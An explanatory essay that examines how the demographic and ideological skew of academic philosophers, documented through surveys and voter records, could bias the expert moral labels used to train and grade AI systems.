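# The demographic and ideological skew of academic philosophy as a bias in expert moral labels

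## Moral labels from philosophers and why the labelers' makeup matters

An expert moral label is a trained ethicist's or philosopher's judgment on a case or an answer, which a developer uses to train or grade an AI system. The people who label a dataset are its panel. Professional philosophers are more secular, further to the left, more often male and more often English-speaking than the people AI systems affect. A skew is a difference of this kind between the makeup of a panel or profession and that of a stated comparison population. Whether this skew distorts philosophers' labels depends partly on facts about philosophers and partly on what a developer wants the labels to capture.

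### From a judgment to a training signal

In an invented case, a dying man asks his daughter whether his estranged son has forgiven him. The son has not, and the daughter asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to say yes. Five ethicists read the case and each records a judgment, called a moral label. Three write "permissible" and two write "wrong".

A developer can use moral labels to train a model in several ways. In supervised learning, the model answers each case, and training adjusts it until its answers match the labels. In reinforcement learning, as Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Here the labels would set the reward, so an answer defending a white lie might earn more than one condemning it.

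Labels can also take the form of a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should make or avoid, each with a weight. Philosophers wrote rubrics for the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025), with weights from −3 to +3. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe rubric scoring by an automated judge as standard for open-ended answers. Suppose one ethicist gives +3 to "recognizes the father's claim to the truth" and +1 to "considers his comfort in his last days", and a colleague reverses the weights. An answer that discusses only comfort earns one point out of four on the first rubric and three out of four on the second. The ethicists' outlooks affect the grade through the weights, even though neither ethicist has given a verdict on the lie.

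Moral judgments can reach a model through written principles as well as through labels. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" whose principles the models use to critique and revise their own responses, so the company does not rely on human feedback alone. The outlook of whoever writes such a document also matters, though it enters through one text rather than thousands of separate judgments.

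Developers commonly resolve disagreements like the one among the five ethicists by majority vote. The resulting majority label keeps only the winning answer, here "permissible", while a label distribution keeps the split, here 60% "permissible" and 40% "wrong". According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, majority labels rest on the traditional assumption that every item has a single correct label and that disagreement is noise. That assumption is sensible for spotting misspelled words, but much less so for the case of the dying father, where the two dissenters may not have made a mistake.

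The choice between the majority label and the full distribution of answers also changes which models count as good. One way to score a model against a distribution is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares. If the observed shares are 60% "permissible" and 40% "wrong", a model that predicts 90% and 10% is off by 0.3 on each answer, for a distance of 0.6, but it is still correct when scored against the majority label.

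Majority voting amplifies the skew of a lopsided panel. Suppose 80% of a pool of ethicists share one outlook, and a set of cases divides people strictly by outlook. If the developer draws five ethicists at random for each case, the majority outlook wins the vote about 94% of the time. If the developer kept every label instead of taking a vote, that outlook would account for 80% of the labels on average. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" because it treats minority judgments as noise. Voting can also discard expert knowledge. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, points out that on complex tasks the true experts may be in the minority.

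### Why developers ask philosophers

In NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), Benjamin Sutherland, who reported on the hiring for The Economist, said that philosophers' training in logic and inference helps developers build models that reason in longer chains. He added that companies also want help making their models safer. Some of the work amounts to labeling in prose. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes giving a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, and asking what one ought to do and why. He challenges the weak points in its argument, then writes a report for the firm on what went well and what went poorly.

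Ethicists are practiced in argument and habitually check whether a judgment on one case is consistent with judgments on similar cases. Philosophers dispute whether this makes ethicists' verdicts more likely to be correct. Ethicists also know normative theories, which are general accounts of right action. The three dominant ones are consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialists judge actions by their consequences. Deontologists judge them by duties and rules, some of which forbid an act even when it would produce the better outcome. Virtue ethicists start from moral character and consider what would be honest or charitable, for example.

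People who hold different normative theories can reach the same moral verdict, which is an answer to a concrete question such as whether capital punishment is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of a person who plainly needs help. A utilitarian (the best-known kind of consequentialist) would help because doing so maximizes well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule such as "do unto others as you would be done by" requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable or benevolent. People who share a theory can also reach different verdicts. For example, two consequentialists who disagree about whether executions deter murder may well disagree about capital punishment.

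In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, some about theories and some about particular acts. A panel could divide evenly among deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics and still agree on nearly every case, so the number of deontologists on a panel is, by itself, weak evidence of which labels it would produce.

The training method may also suit some moral theories better than others. Gabriel suggested in 2020 that reinforcement learning fits consequentialism more easily than it fits rights-based theories, because it maximizes total reward over time, while those theories rule out certain acts whatever the total. If he is right, some of the deontological content in a panel's labels could be lost in training, however the developer chose the panel.

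### When a skewed panel biases the labels

A skewed panel biases the labels only if it differs from the comparison population in some trait, that trait is associated with different judgments on the cases at hand, and the target (what the labels are meant to capture) does not call for the difference.

The trait and the judgments combine by multiplication. Let *a* be the share of the panel that is secular and *b* the share of the population that is secular. Let *p* be the rate at which secular people call some act permissible, and *q* the rate among religious people. The gap between the panel's rate of "permissible" and the population's is then

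(*a* − *b*) × (*p* − *q*).

In a hypothetical case, 80% of the panel and 50% of the population are secular, and 70% of secular people but 30% of religious people call the act permissible. The panel would then label the act "permissible" 62% of the time, and the population 50%. This 12-point gap is the difference in the share of secular people (0.3) multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups call the act permissible (0.4). If secular and religious people judged the act alike, the gap would be zero, however secular the panel. Similarly, a panel made up entirely of left-handers would be very unrepresentative, but there is no reason to expect that to change its labels on lying to the dying.

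The formula assumes that secular philosophers make the same moral judgments as other secular people. If studying philosophy changes people's views, or if philosophy attracts atypical secular people, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the formula's estimate.

Survey researchers face the same problem when some people do not answer. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that the resulting bias depends both on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from those who answered. It cites a study that compared two surveys, one with a 25% response rate and one with 50%, on 84 results. The surveys were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of these and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. But people who do volunteer work are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to include too many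 volunteers, and the usual demographic adjustments do not remove the error. Bias is therefore a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey as a whole. The same must be true of panels of ethicists, so one panel might match the public closely on promise-keeping and differ greatly from it on abortion.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether biased labels produce a biased model, with tweets instead of moral dilemmas. Their simulated population was split equally between two types of people, one more likely than the other to find a tweet offensive. For each tweet, a balanced dataset had six annotations from each type, while an unbalanced one had nine from the less easily offended type and three from the other. If a tweet offends 30% of the less easily offended type and 70% of the other,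 and so half the population, the balanced dataset would average 50% "offensive" labels and the unbalanced one 40%.

Eckman and colleagues then trained a language model on each dataset. The models trained on lopsided data gave probabilities further from the population's actual split, and the error grew as the two types of annotators disagreed more. Their accuracy on the yes-or-no question hardly differed from that of the models trained on balanced data, so a developer who checks a model only against majority labels could miss the effect. The pattern was less stable for hate speech, which was rare in the data. The simulation shows that the mechanism works when annotators differ by a known amount, but it doesn't measure how much ethicists differ from other people.

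Much of the evidence for that comes as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two answers or traits go together. At 1 they rise and fall in perfect step, at −1 one rises exactly as the other falls, and at 0 there is neither tendency. When two yes-or-no questions each split people evenly, *r* equals the gap between the groups. For example, if being secular correlates at 0.2 with calling an act permissible, then 60% of secular people and 40% of religious people call it permissible. The invented example above, with its 70% and 30%, corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. At 0.2, the same skew would shift the panel's labels by 6 points instead of 12.

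When being secular correlates with a moral verdict, being secular might lead people to the verdict, the verdict might lead them away from religion, or their upbringing might explain both. The cause often doesn't matter for estimating how far a panel's labels lean, but it does matter when someone argues that the lean comes from expertise.

### Three targets, and one panel judged against each

Whether a lean in the labels counts as a bias depends on the target they are meant to capture. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether a model should represent average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus or something else, and observes that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice". Three targets cover most of what developers might intend.

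If the labels are meant to reflect the public's views, they should match what a stated population thinks and be judged against a good survey of that population. Eckman and colleagues take this target for granted. By this standard, any difference between the labels and the population's views is an error, however expert the panel is.

If the target is moral truth, the labels should be correct, whether or not they are popular. Gabriel stresses that people can be mistaken, so nobody can work out what is right just by studying what people already believe or do. A panel that disagrees with the public may be closer to the truth. But there are no known correct answers to check it against, and Gabriel's own question, "Who is the moral expert from which AI should learn?", has no agreed answer.

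The remaining target is judgments that people with different outlooks can accept. Gabriel favors something close to this. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, despite wide differences in their moral beliefs. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes the related argument that the people a model affects should recognize and endorse the values behind it.

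In a hypothetical panel of ten ethicists, eight say it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, while two in ten people in the population would say so. Measured against the public's views, the panel overweights critics of meat-eating, giving their view a share of the labels that is 60 percentage points too large.

If eating such meat is in fact wrong, the panel's labels are closer to the moral truth than the public's views, and "correcting" them to match the population would make them worse. If it is not wrong, the panel's labels are badly mistaken, and any model trained on them would be too.

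If a label should be acceptable to people with different outlooks, both "wrong" and "permissible" seem like poor labels for factory farming, because a large group rejects each one. The panel might do better to reward an answer that sets out the case against factory farming fairly and leaves the decision to the person asking. By this standard, even a perfectly representative panel can fall short. Ten people who mirrored the population would vote eight to two for "permissible", and a majority label would leave out the view of the two. The panel needs someone who can tell the others which answers a committed vegan, or a devout cattle farmer, could not accept. One such person may be enough, even when the group is too small to get a seat under proportional representation.

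## Surveys and records of who academic philosophers are

How far a panel's labels lean depends partly on how far its makeup differs from the population's, the (*a* − *b*) in the formula above. To estimate *a*, researchers have either surveyed philosophers or looked them up in public records. Surveys can cover many countries and ask about beliefs, but most people invited don't respond. Voter rolls don't depend on people responding, but they show little beyond party, and only in parts of the United States. Together, these sources provide strong evidence about philosophers' religion and politics, fair evidence about their gender, and poor evidence about their ethnicity and language.

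### Who answered the PhilPapers Survey

Bourget and Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers Survey online from mid-October to mid-November of that year. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, they invited every philosopher with a tenure-track or permanent post in a department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members. Elsewhere, they invited only philosophers who had published in one of a wide range of English-language venues and whose department had at least four such people. The target population was 7,685 philosophers, 6,112 of them in the six English-speaking countries. Each received up to three emails, and 1,785 completed the survey, a response rate of 23%.

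Respondents answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of 60 additional ones, and could answer the rest if they wished. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the organizers also collected each person's specialization, nationality, country of work, country of PhD, gender, year of birth, philosophical tradition and favored philosophers. The list does not include race, religious affiliation or political party.

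The 23% response rate leaves plenty of room for the nonresponse problem described above, which Bourget and Chalmers call respondent bias. They could check for some of it because their database had an entry for almost everyone they invited. They estimated gender from first names, using US census records, and specialty from publications, then divided each group's share of the respondents by its share of the target population. A result of 1 means that a group answered at the average rate. The result was 1.12 for men and 0.77 for women, so about 26% of the men and about 18% of the women answered.

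Specialty mattered more than gender. The figure was 1.54 for philosophers who work on metaphysics and epistemology (the study of what exists and of what we can know) and 0.89 for those in value theory, which includes ethics. The lowest figure, 0.51, was for "traditions", a cluster that includes Asian, African and continental philosophy.

Bourget and Chalmers gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the target population on gender and specialty. This changed few results by more than three percentage points. That is reassuring, but the weighting would not correct the results if religious philosophers were less willing to answer than secular ones of the same gender and specialty.

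### Religion

On the question of God, 18.9% of respondents accepted or leaned toward theism and 66.9% accepted or leaned toward atheism. Another 14.0% gave a different answer, such as agnosticism. The correction for gender and specialty raised the theist share by 0.3 points and lowered the atheist share by 1.5.

Roughly eight in ten American adults say they believe in God, and about three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion. Neither figure is exactly comparable to the philosophers' answers. Someone who tells a pollster she believes in God may mean a vague higher power, while a philosopher who reads "theism" probably thinks of an all-powerful and all-knowing creator. Many Buddhists identify with a religion without being theists. Still, differences in wording seem unlikely to explain a gap of around 60 points.

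The 77% of philosophers who did not complete the survey cannot plausibly explain the gap between philosophers and the public either. If theists were only half as likely as other philosophers to complete it, they would make up about 32% of the target population instead of 19%, still far below the public's figure. For the true share to be 80%, theists would need to have responded at about one-seventeenth the rate of other philosophers. The exact size of the secular skew is uncertain, but its existence is about as well established as anything in this literature.

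The skew varies within the profession. For comparison with a 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers looked separately at 100 departments, most of them chosen for their scores in a well-known ranking of PhD programs. In these departments, 12.5% of respondents were theists and 74.2% were atheists. A developer who recruits from prestigious departments should therefore expect a more secular panel than the overall figures suggest. Philosophy of religion is the main exception. Among its specialists who chose either theism or atheism, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

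These proportions matter most for small panels. If a developer drew five of the survey's respondents at random, the panel would contain no theist about 35% of the time.

The survey shows much less about religious life. A theist may never attend a service, and an atheist may keep the Sabbath and send his children to a religious school. For some moral questions, such as what children owe their parents, upbringing and practice could matter as much as belief in God. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Political Affiliations of American Philosophers, Political Scientists, and Other Academics*, guessed that more than 80% of professional philosophers are not religious. The later survey's 18.9% fits that guess well if being religious means believing in God, but it doesn't measure practice.

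### Where philosophers place themselves between left and right

In the PhilPapers Survey, 53.0% of those who answered a question on capitalism and socialism favored socialism, and 29.5% favored capitalism. This was one of the additional questions, so people who enjoy filling in surveys might have had too much influence on the result. Bourget and Chalmers checked this by looking only at people who received the question among their required 50, and support for socialism barely changed. Correcting for gender and specialty then raised it by almost four points. But "socialism" can mean anything from a generous welfare state to public ownership of industry, so the answers are a rough guide to philosophers' politics at best.

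Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), in *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, asked about politics directly. In June and July 2018 they recruited participants through PHILOS-L, an email list with 10,896 members in more than 60 countries. Of the 1,069 people who took part, 794 remained after the researchers applied exclusion rules they had set in advance. About 67% lived in Europe and 22% in North America. Graduate students made up 38% of the sample, professors of all ranks 29%, and undergraduates 5%. Participants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (very left-leaning) through 4 (moderate) to 7 (very right-leaning). The researchers avoided the American terms "liberal" and "conservative" because their meanings differ between countries.

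Overall, 75% placed themselves on the left, 11% called themselves moderate and 14% placed themselves on the right. The split was 78% left, 8% moderate and 14% right on social or ethical issues, and 73%, 9% and 18% on economic issues. The published averages put participants further left on economic issues, but the two numbers seem to have been swapped. Averages calculated from the counts are 2.55 on social issues and 2.77 on economic ones, where lower is further left. This small difference matters for moral labeling because a chatbot's users probably ask for moral advice about family, sex and death more often than about tax rates.

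Peters and colleagues also published counts by area of specialization, and the shares below are calculated from those counts. Participants could choose several areas, so the groups overlap.

| Area | Participants | Left | Moderate | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political philosophy | 293 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Philosophy of science | 172 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Ethics | 280 | 78% | 9% | 14% |
| Epistemology | 161 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
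| Metaphysics | 140 | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Philosophy of mind | 139 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| History of philosophy | 170 | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Logic | 55 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Philosophy of religion | 61 | 46% | 13% | 41% |

Ethicists, the people a developer would most likely hire, are close to the sample average. A random panel of five ethicists would have no right-leaning member about 47% of the time. Philosophers of religion are much more evenly split, but the sample includes only 61 of them, so sampling error alone could put either share off by about 12 points.

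The many students in the sample probably did little to skew its political results, because graduate students and professors had similar politics. Among full, associate and assistant professors taken together, 76% were on the left and 14% on the right, compared with 75% and 14% of graduate students. Politics varied more with philosophical style. Analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments, stresses explicit argument and logical precision, while continental philosophy grew mainly out of German and French thought of the last two centuries. About 73% of the analytic philosophers were on the left, compared with 81% of the continental ones.

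The 1,069 participants were about a tenth of the list's members, and it is hard to know how well they represent the rest because Peters and colleagues, unlike Bourget and Chalmers, had no database with which to compare them. A survey about political hostility could attract conservatives with a grievance, which would make the right look larger than it is, or put off conservatives who worry about exposure, which would make it look smaller.

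Self-described ideology also depends on where people place the center. Langbert and Stevens (2020), in *Partisan registration and contributions of faculty in flagship colleges*, warn that professors surrounded by left-leaning colleagues may come to see the center as further left than it is. A philosopher who calls herself moderate might then be well to the left of moderates outside academia. Participants in the 2018 survey rated their colleagues as slightly further left than themselves. We would expect this if many of them judged their own position relative to a left-leaning department, though other explanations are possible.

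In an earlier survey of North American academics, which Peters and colleagues cite, 79% of the philosophy professors were liberal and 4% were conservative. The survey included only 26 philosophers, so the 4% was one person. In the American public, by contrast, conservatives outnumber liberals.

### Party registration in the United States

In many American states, voters can register with a party and the records are public. Researchers who use them don't need professors to answer a survey or to judge where the political center is. Schwitzgebel collected 375 records of philosophers in California, Florida and North Carolina while studying whether ethics professors vote more often than other people. Of these, 87.2% were Democrats and 7.7% were Republicans, and most of the rest belonged to the Green Party or other small parties. Political scientists were 82.7% Democratic and 12.4% Republican.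 The Democratic and Republican shares were 75.4% and 22.9% in a random comparison group from all other departments, and 54.3% and 40.3% among California voters who had stated a party.

Peters and colleagues summarize three other registration studies, reported by Klein and Stern in 2009, that found 5, 9 and 24 Democratic philosophers for every Republican one. Democrats therefore made up 83%, 90% and 96% of the philosophers registered with either major party, a narrower spread than the ratios suggest. When there are few Republicans, a difference of a handful of people can double the ratio while hardly changing the makeup of the field.

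In a larger count, Langbert and Stevens looked up 12,372 tenured and tenure-track professors in nine disciplines at the two highest-ranked private and two highest-ranked public institutions in each of 30 states and the District of Columbia. The results were published by the National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group that has long complained of left-wing dominance on campus. The group's interest in the outcome is a reason for caution, but the method is much the same as Schwitzgebel's, and the philosophy results are close to his, with 11.4 Democrats per Republican compared with about 11.3 in his data.

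The ratio for philosophy is high but not extreme for the humanities and social sciences. Langbert and Stevens found 3 Democrats per Republican in economics, 11.5 in psychology, 26.8 in English and 42.2 in anthropology. According to the abstract of a journal version, *Partisan registration of faculty in flagship colleges* (2021), the ratio also varies with age, gender, region and religious affiliation.

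Academics have more education than most people, and educated Americans tend to be Democrats, so part of the skew might reflect education rather than philosophy. *Homogenous*, Langbert's study of 51 liberal arts colleges, gives a Democrat-to-Republican ratio of 1.6 to 1 for Americans with some graduate school. The table lists this ratio alongside the others, and its last column counts only members of the two major parties.

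| Group | Source | Democrats per Republican | Democrats' share of the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers in three states | Schwitzgebel | 11.3 | 92% |
| Philosophers at top-ranked colleges | Langbert and Stevens | 11.4 | 92% |
| Professors in all nine disciplines | Langbert and Stevens | 8.5 | 89% |
| Professors outside philosophy and political science, three states | Schwitzgebel | 3.3 | 77% |
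| Americans with some graduate school | Langbert | 1.6 | 62% |
| US adults, 2016 | Gallup, cited by Langbert and Stevens | 1.1 | 53% |

Graduate education seems to account for about 9 points of the 39-point gap between philosophers and the public. The rest must come from something else about academics, or about philosophers in particular.

These ratios are easy to misread because they leave out everyone who belongs to neither party. In the whole sample of 12,372 professors, registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans 8.5 to 1, but they made up 48.4% of the total, less than half. Another 5.7% were registered Republicans, and the remaining 46% were independents, belonged to small parties or had no registration on record.

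A newer count shows how much the ratio of Democrats to Republicans depends on the choice of institutions. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched salary records from 33 state flagship universities to voter files. At the average university, 41% of the faculty were Democrats, 12% were Republicans, 18% had no party and 29% were not registered, which gives only 3.4 Democrats per Republican. The sample included lecturers as well as professors, and fields such as medicine and business, where Republicans are less rare, but no private universities. Among the 14 universities with departmental data, the Democratic share ran from 35% in engineering to 63% in history. The researchers do not report a separate figure for philosophy. Philosophy's ratio of 11.4 comes from a different kind of institution, so comparing it with the 3.4 does not show how much more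 partisan philosophers are than their colleagues.

Baum and colleagues also examined who is missing from voter rolls. In a random sample of 330 faculty members, 39% of those they could not match to a voter record had a degree from outside the United States, compared with 11% of those they could match. Many of the unmatched are presumably not citizens, so registration studies describe philosophers who are US citizens better than they describe US philosophy faculty as a whole.

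Counts of philosophers at a single university are too small to show much. The Buckley Institute, which campaigns for more political diversity at Yale, identified no Republicans in the philosophy department in its *2024 Yale Faculty Political Diversity Report* (2024). Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left' Than Bernie* (2026) mentions a more recent analysis that found one. The pattern is clearer in the institute's *2025 Faculty Political Diversity Report* (2025), which classified 88.0% of 409 humanities faculty at Yale as Democrats, 10.8% as independents and 1.2% as Republicans. A Gallup survey from August 2024, cited in the 2024 report, found that 31% of Americans identified as Democrats, 30% as Republicans and 39% as independents.

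Party membership is also a loose guide to moral outlook. According to survey figures that Langbert and Stevens cite, only 46% of Democrats in the general public describe their views as liberal, while 39% say moderate and 14% conservative. A panel made up entirely of Democrats could therefore hold quite a range of opinions. The 2018 self-ratings suggest that philosophers' views are less varied than that, though most of the respondents live in Europe.

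Campaign donations give some idea of how far left academics are, because researchers can score donors by the politicians they support. In a study of 55 leading universities, Primo found that the typical faculty donor in 2024 was about as far left as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. But only just over a quarter of the faculty had a donation score, and they may well hold stronger views than colleagues who never give. Baum and colleagues used the same kind of score, on which negative numbers are liberal, and found an average of −0.89 for Democratic faculty and −0.17 for Republican faculty. Even the Republican faculty were, on average, slightly left of the average donor. If philosophers follow this pattern, a developer who recruits a Republican philosopher to balance a panel may get someone much more moderate than the typical Republican voter.

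These American figures have no worldwide equivalent. Other countries have different parties, and the same opinion on health care can be left-wing in Texas and unremarkable in Sweden. The political skew is therefore well measured relative to the American public, but hardly at all relative to the world population. On some issues it could even change direction, depending on which countries a developer compares philosophers with.

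### Gender and ethnicity

In the PhilPapers Survey, 1,365 respondents were men, 357 were women, 9 gave another gender and 54 did not say. Women were 21% of those who answered the question. They were less likely than men to complete the survey, so their share of the target population must be higher. Dividing each gender's share by its response figure, 0.77 for women and 1.12 for men, puts women at about 27%.

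The calculation is rough, because the response figures use genders guessed from first names and the survey counts use what people reported. But its result agrees with the sample that Peters and colleagues recruited in a quite different way, in which 213 of 794 participants (27%) were women. Women make up half of the population in the United States and the world, so their share of philosophers is a little over half their share of the population. Their exact share of philosophers could be a few points higher or lower, but no plausible error would bring it near 50%.

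The gender imbalance may be shrinking. In the prestigious departments that Bourget and Chalmers tracked, the share of respondents who were women rose from 17.4% in 2009 to 22% in 2020, and the gap in the 2020 survey looked somewhat smaller among the youngest philosophers. They caution that such changes may reflect who chose to answer in each year.

Langbert and Stevens found 16.4 Democrats per Republican among women and 6.4 among men in the nine disciplines they studied. If the same pattern holds within philosophy, a developer who recruits more women to a panel to correct its gender skew will make its political skew slightly worse, unless she also takes politics into account.

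There is much less evidence on ethnicity, because the PhilPapers organizers did not ask about it. Peters and colleagues did, and 691 of their 794 participants (87%) were White. Another 29 were multiracial, 24 were Asian, 17 were Hispanic or Latino, 17 were Middle Eastern or North African, and 3 were Black. Non-Hispanic White people make up a little under 60% of the US population. About six in ten of the world's people live in Asia, while 3% of this sample was ethnically Asian.

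The comparison with the United States is not quite fair, because two-thirds of the participants lived in Europe, where the population is whiter. The sample also came from an English-language email list, so it would include few philosophers from Chinese or Nigerian universities, however many there are. The figures leave little doubt that the philosophers such a list reaches are disproportionately White, but they don't show how much American philosophers, or philosophers worldwide, differ in racial makeup from the people around them.

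### Country and language

Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the PhilPapers Survey, 1,004 (56%) worked in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Another 203 worked in the United Kingdom, 123 in Canada, 73 in Australia and 56 in Germany. Fewer respondents, 859, were US citizens, because American departments employ many philosophers from abroad. India and mainland China together have more than a third of the world's population, but neither had enough respondents to be named in the published table of countries.

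These numbers can't measure how Anglophone philosophy is, because Bourget and Chalmers used language to decide whom to invite outside the English-speaking countries. Within those countries they invited philosophers whatever language they published in, but elsewhere they invited only those with a publication in an English-language venue. An ethicist in Kyoto who had written six books in Japanese but published nothing in an English-language venue could not have been invited, while a colleague at the same university with one paper in an English-language journal could have been.

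Under this rule, the six English-speaking countries accounted for 80% of the people invited and 80% of those who answered. Their share of respondents largely reflects their share of invitations, and would have been lower if the organizers had invited philosophers who write only in Spanish, Arabic or Chinese. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that they had too little information about philosophers who do not publish in English, and that they drew most of their questions from English-language traditions.

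The survey's figures on philosophical tradition have a similar problem. About 80% of respondents (1,430) described themselves as analytic and 6% (113) as continental. In the mostly European sample that Peters and colleagues gathered, 58% worked in analytic philosophy and 28% in continental philosophy. Some of this difference must be geographical, and some probably comes from respondent bias, since specialists in the "traditions" cluster completed the PhilPapers Survey at about half the average rate. The survey's organizers did not correct for region, reasoning that where philosophers work is only weakly related to their views. That may be true of the people they surveyed, who all work or publish in English-speaking philosophy, but it is weak evidence about those they left out.

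Peters and colleagues did not restrict their sample by publication, but they had only 9 participants in East Asia, 10 in South America and 5 in Africa. People who don't read English have little reason to join an English-language email list. Measuring the language skew properly would require counting philosophers in every country, whatever language they write in, and surveying them about their views in that language.

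The makeup of the world's philosophers may matter less to a developer than the makeup of those it can hire. A company that advertises in English for ethicists to label English conversations will draw on much the same people as the PhilPapers Survey did. Everyone on such a panel would speak English, compared with only about one in five people worldwide. So although the survey is a poor measure of how Anglophone the profession is, it describes the pool of candidates for such a panel fairly well.

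## Opinion surveys comparing philosophers' moral verdicts with the public's

A skewed panel biases its labels only if its members also judge cases differently from other people. On some questions we can check this directly, because pollsters have asked the public about much the same acts that Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about in 2020. Philosophers and Americans differ by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points on abortion, capital punishment and eating meat, but philosophers and the public hardly differ on the best-known version of the trolley problem.

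### The verdicts side by side

The best recent figures on the American public's moral views come from Pew Research Center and Gallup. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports on two Pew surveys from spring 2025, one of 3,605 adults and one of 8,937. Respondents called each of 15 behaviors morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Gallup asks a similar question every May but offers only "acceptable" and "wrong". Its 2026 results appear in *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

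*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to the trolley problem from 70,000 visitors to a website. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley.

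| Question | Philosophers, 2020 | Public | Source for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 81.7% permissible, 13.1% impermissible | 21% acceptable, 31% not a moral issue, 47% wrong | Evans and Corichi |
| | | 49% acceptable, 41% wrong | Gallup |
| Capital punishment | 17.7% permissible, 75.1% impermissible | 38% acceptable, 26% not a moral issue, 34% wrong | Evans and Corichi |
| | | 52% acceptable, 39% wrong | Gallup |
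| Eating animals | 48.0% permissible, 44.9% impermissible | 41% acceptable, 54% not a moral issue, 4% wrong | Evans and Corichi |
| Human genetic engineering | 64.2% permissible, 19.5% impermissible | No matching question | |
| Capitalism or socialism | 29.5% capitalism, 53.0% socialism | No matching question | |
| Switch case | 63.4% switch, 13.3% don't | 81% switch | Awad and colleagues |
| Footbridge case | 22.0% push, 56.0% don't | 51% push | Awad and colleagues |

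The philosophers' figures include both those who accept an answer and those who lean toward it, but exclude anyone who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it. The 44.9% against eating animals consists of 26.5% who would still allow animal products such as milk and 18.4% who would not. Gallup's 39% on capital punishment comes from the Death Penalty Information Center's account of the poll.

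Philosophers are more permissive than the public about abortion and much stricter about the death penalty and eating meat. A model trained on their verdicts would therefore raise fewer moral objections than the average American on the first topic and more on the other two.

Majority voting would widen these gaps. Among people who gave one of the two main answers, 86% of philosophers and 54% of the Americans in Gallup's poll found abortion permissible. If a developer took a majority vote of five random philosophers, the label would be "permissible" about 98% of the time, compared with 58% for five random Americans. On capital punishment, the label would be "impermissible" 95% of the time with five philosophers and 37% with five Americans.

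### What the differences in wording do to the gaps

PhilPapers asked about first-trimester abortion with "no special circumstances", while the pollsters asked about abortion in general. Some Americans who call abortion wrong are presumably thinking of later abortions. Few Americans hold an all-or-nothing view. According to Pew Research Center's *Social and moral considerations on abortion* (2022), just 7% of US adults called abortion morally acceptable in every case. So the true gap on first-trimester abortion is probably smaller than the 28 to 34 points in the table.

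Polls about the law would be a worse comparison than polls about morality, because someone can think abortion is wrong and still want it to be legal. Most Americans say abortion should be legal in all or most cases, so a developer who compared philosophers' moral verdicts with those polls would probably underestimate the gap between philosophers' moral views and the public's.

On capital punishment, "permissible" is ambiguous in a different way. A philosopher who thinks that some murderers deserve to die, but that no real court is reliable enough to sentence them, could reasonably give either answer. The same ambiguity affects the public's answers, so it is hard to know whether it widens or narrows the gap between the two groups.

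Geography matters more here, because 44% of the philosophers worked outside the United States, mostly in countries that have abolished the death penalty. Even if all of them answered "impermissible", at least 56% of the philosophers in the United States must have done the same for the total to reach 75%, and 56% is still well above the public's 34% or 39%. The difference in dates hardly matters, since Gallup's figure for "wrong" was 40% in 2020.

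The main difference between the questions about meat is that Americans could answer "not a moral issue", and 54% did. This answer seems close to "permissible", since few people would say it of something they thought wrong, but it expresses a different attitude. If someone asked a chatbot for a lamb stew recipe, an ethicist who objects to meat might give an answer credit for suggesting lentils, while many Americans would find the suggestion out of place, whatever its merits. The philosophers' question was also about "ordinary circumstances", which may have led some to think of factory farms, but I doubt this explains much of the 41-point gap.

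No comparable figure exists for the public's view of human genetic engineering. In Gallup's poll, 59% of Americans accepted medical research on stem cells from human embryos, while a large majority rejected cloning humans. Public acceptance of genetic engineering could fall anywhere between the two, because the phrase covers both curing an inherited disease and choosing a child's height. The philosophers' figure is also less certain than most. Bourget and Chalmers put the share who consider genetic engineering permissible at 58.8% when they counted people who skipped the question, but at 53.1% when they counted only those who had to answer it and corrected for gender and specialty.

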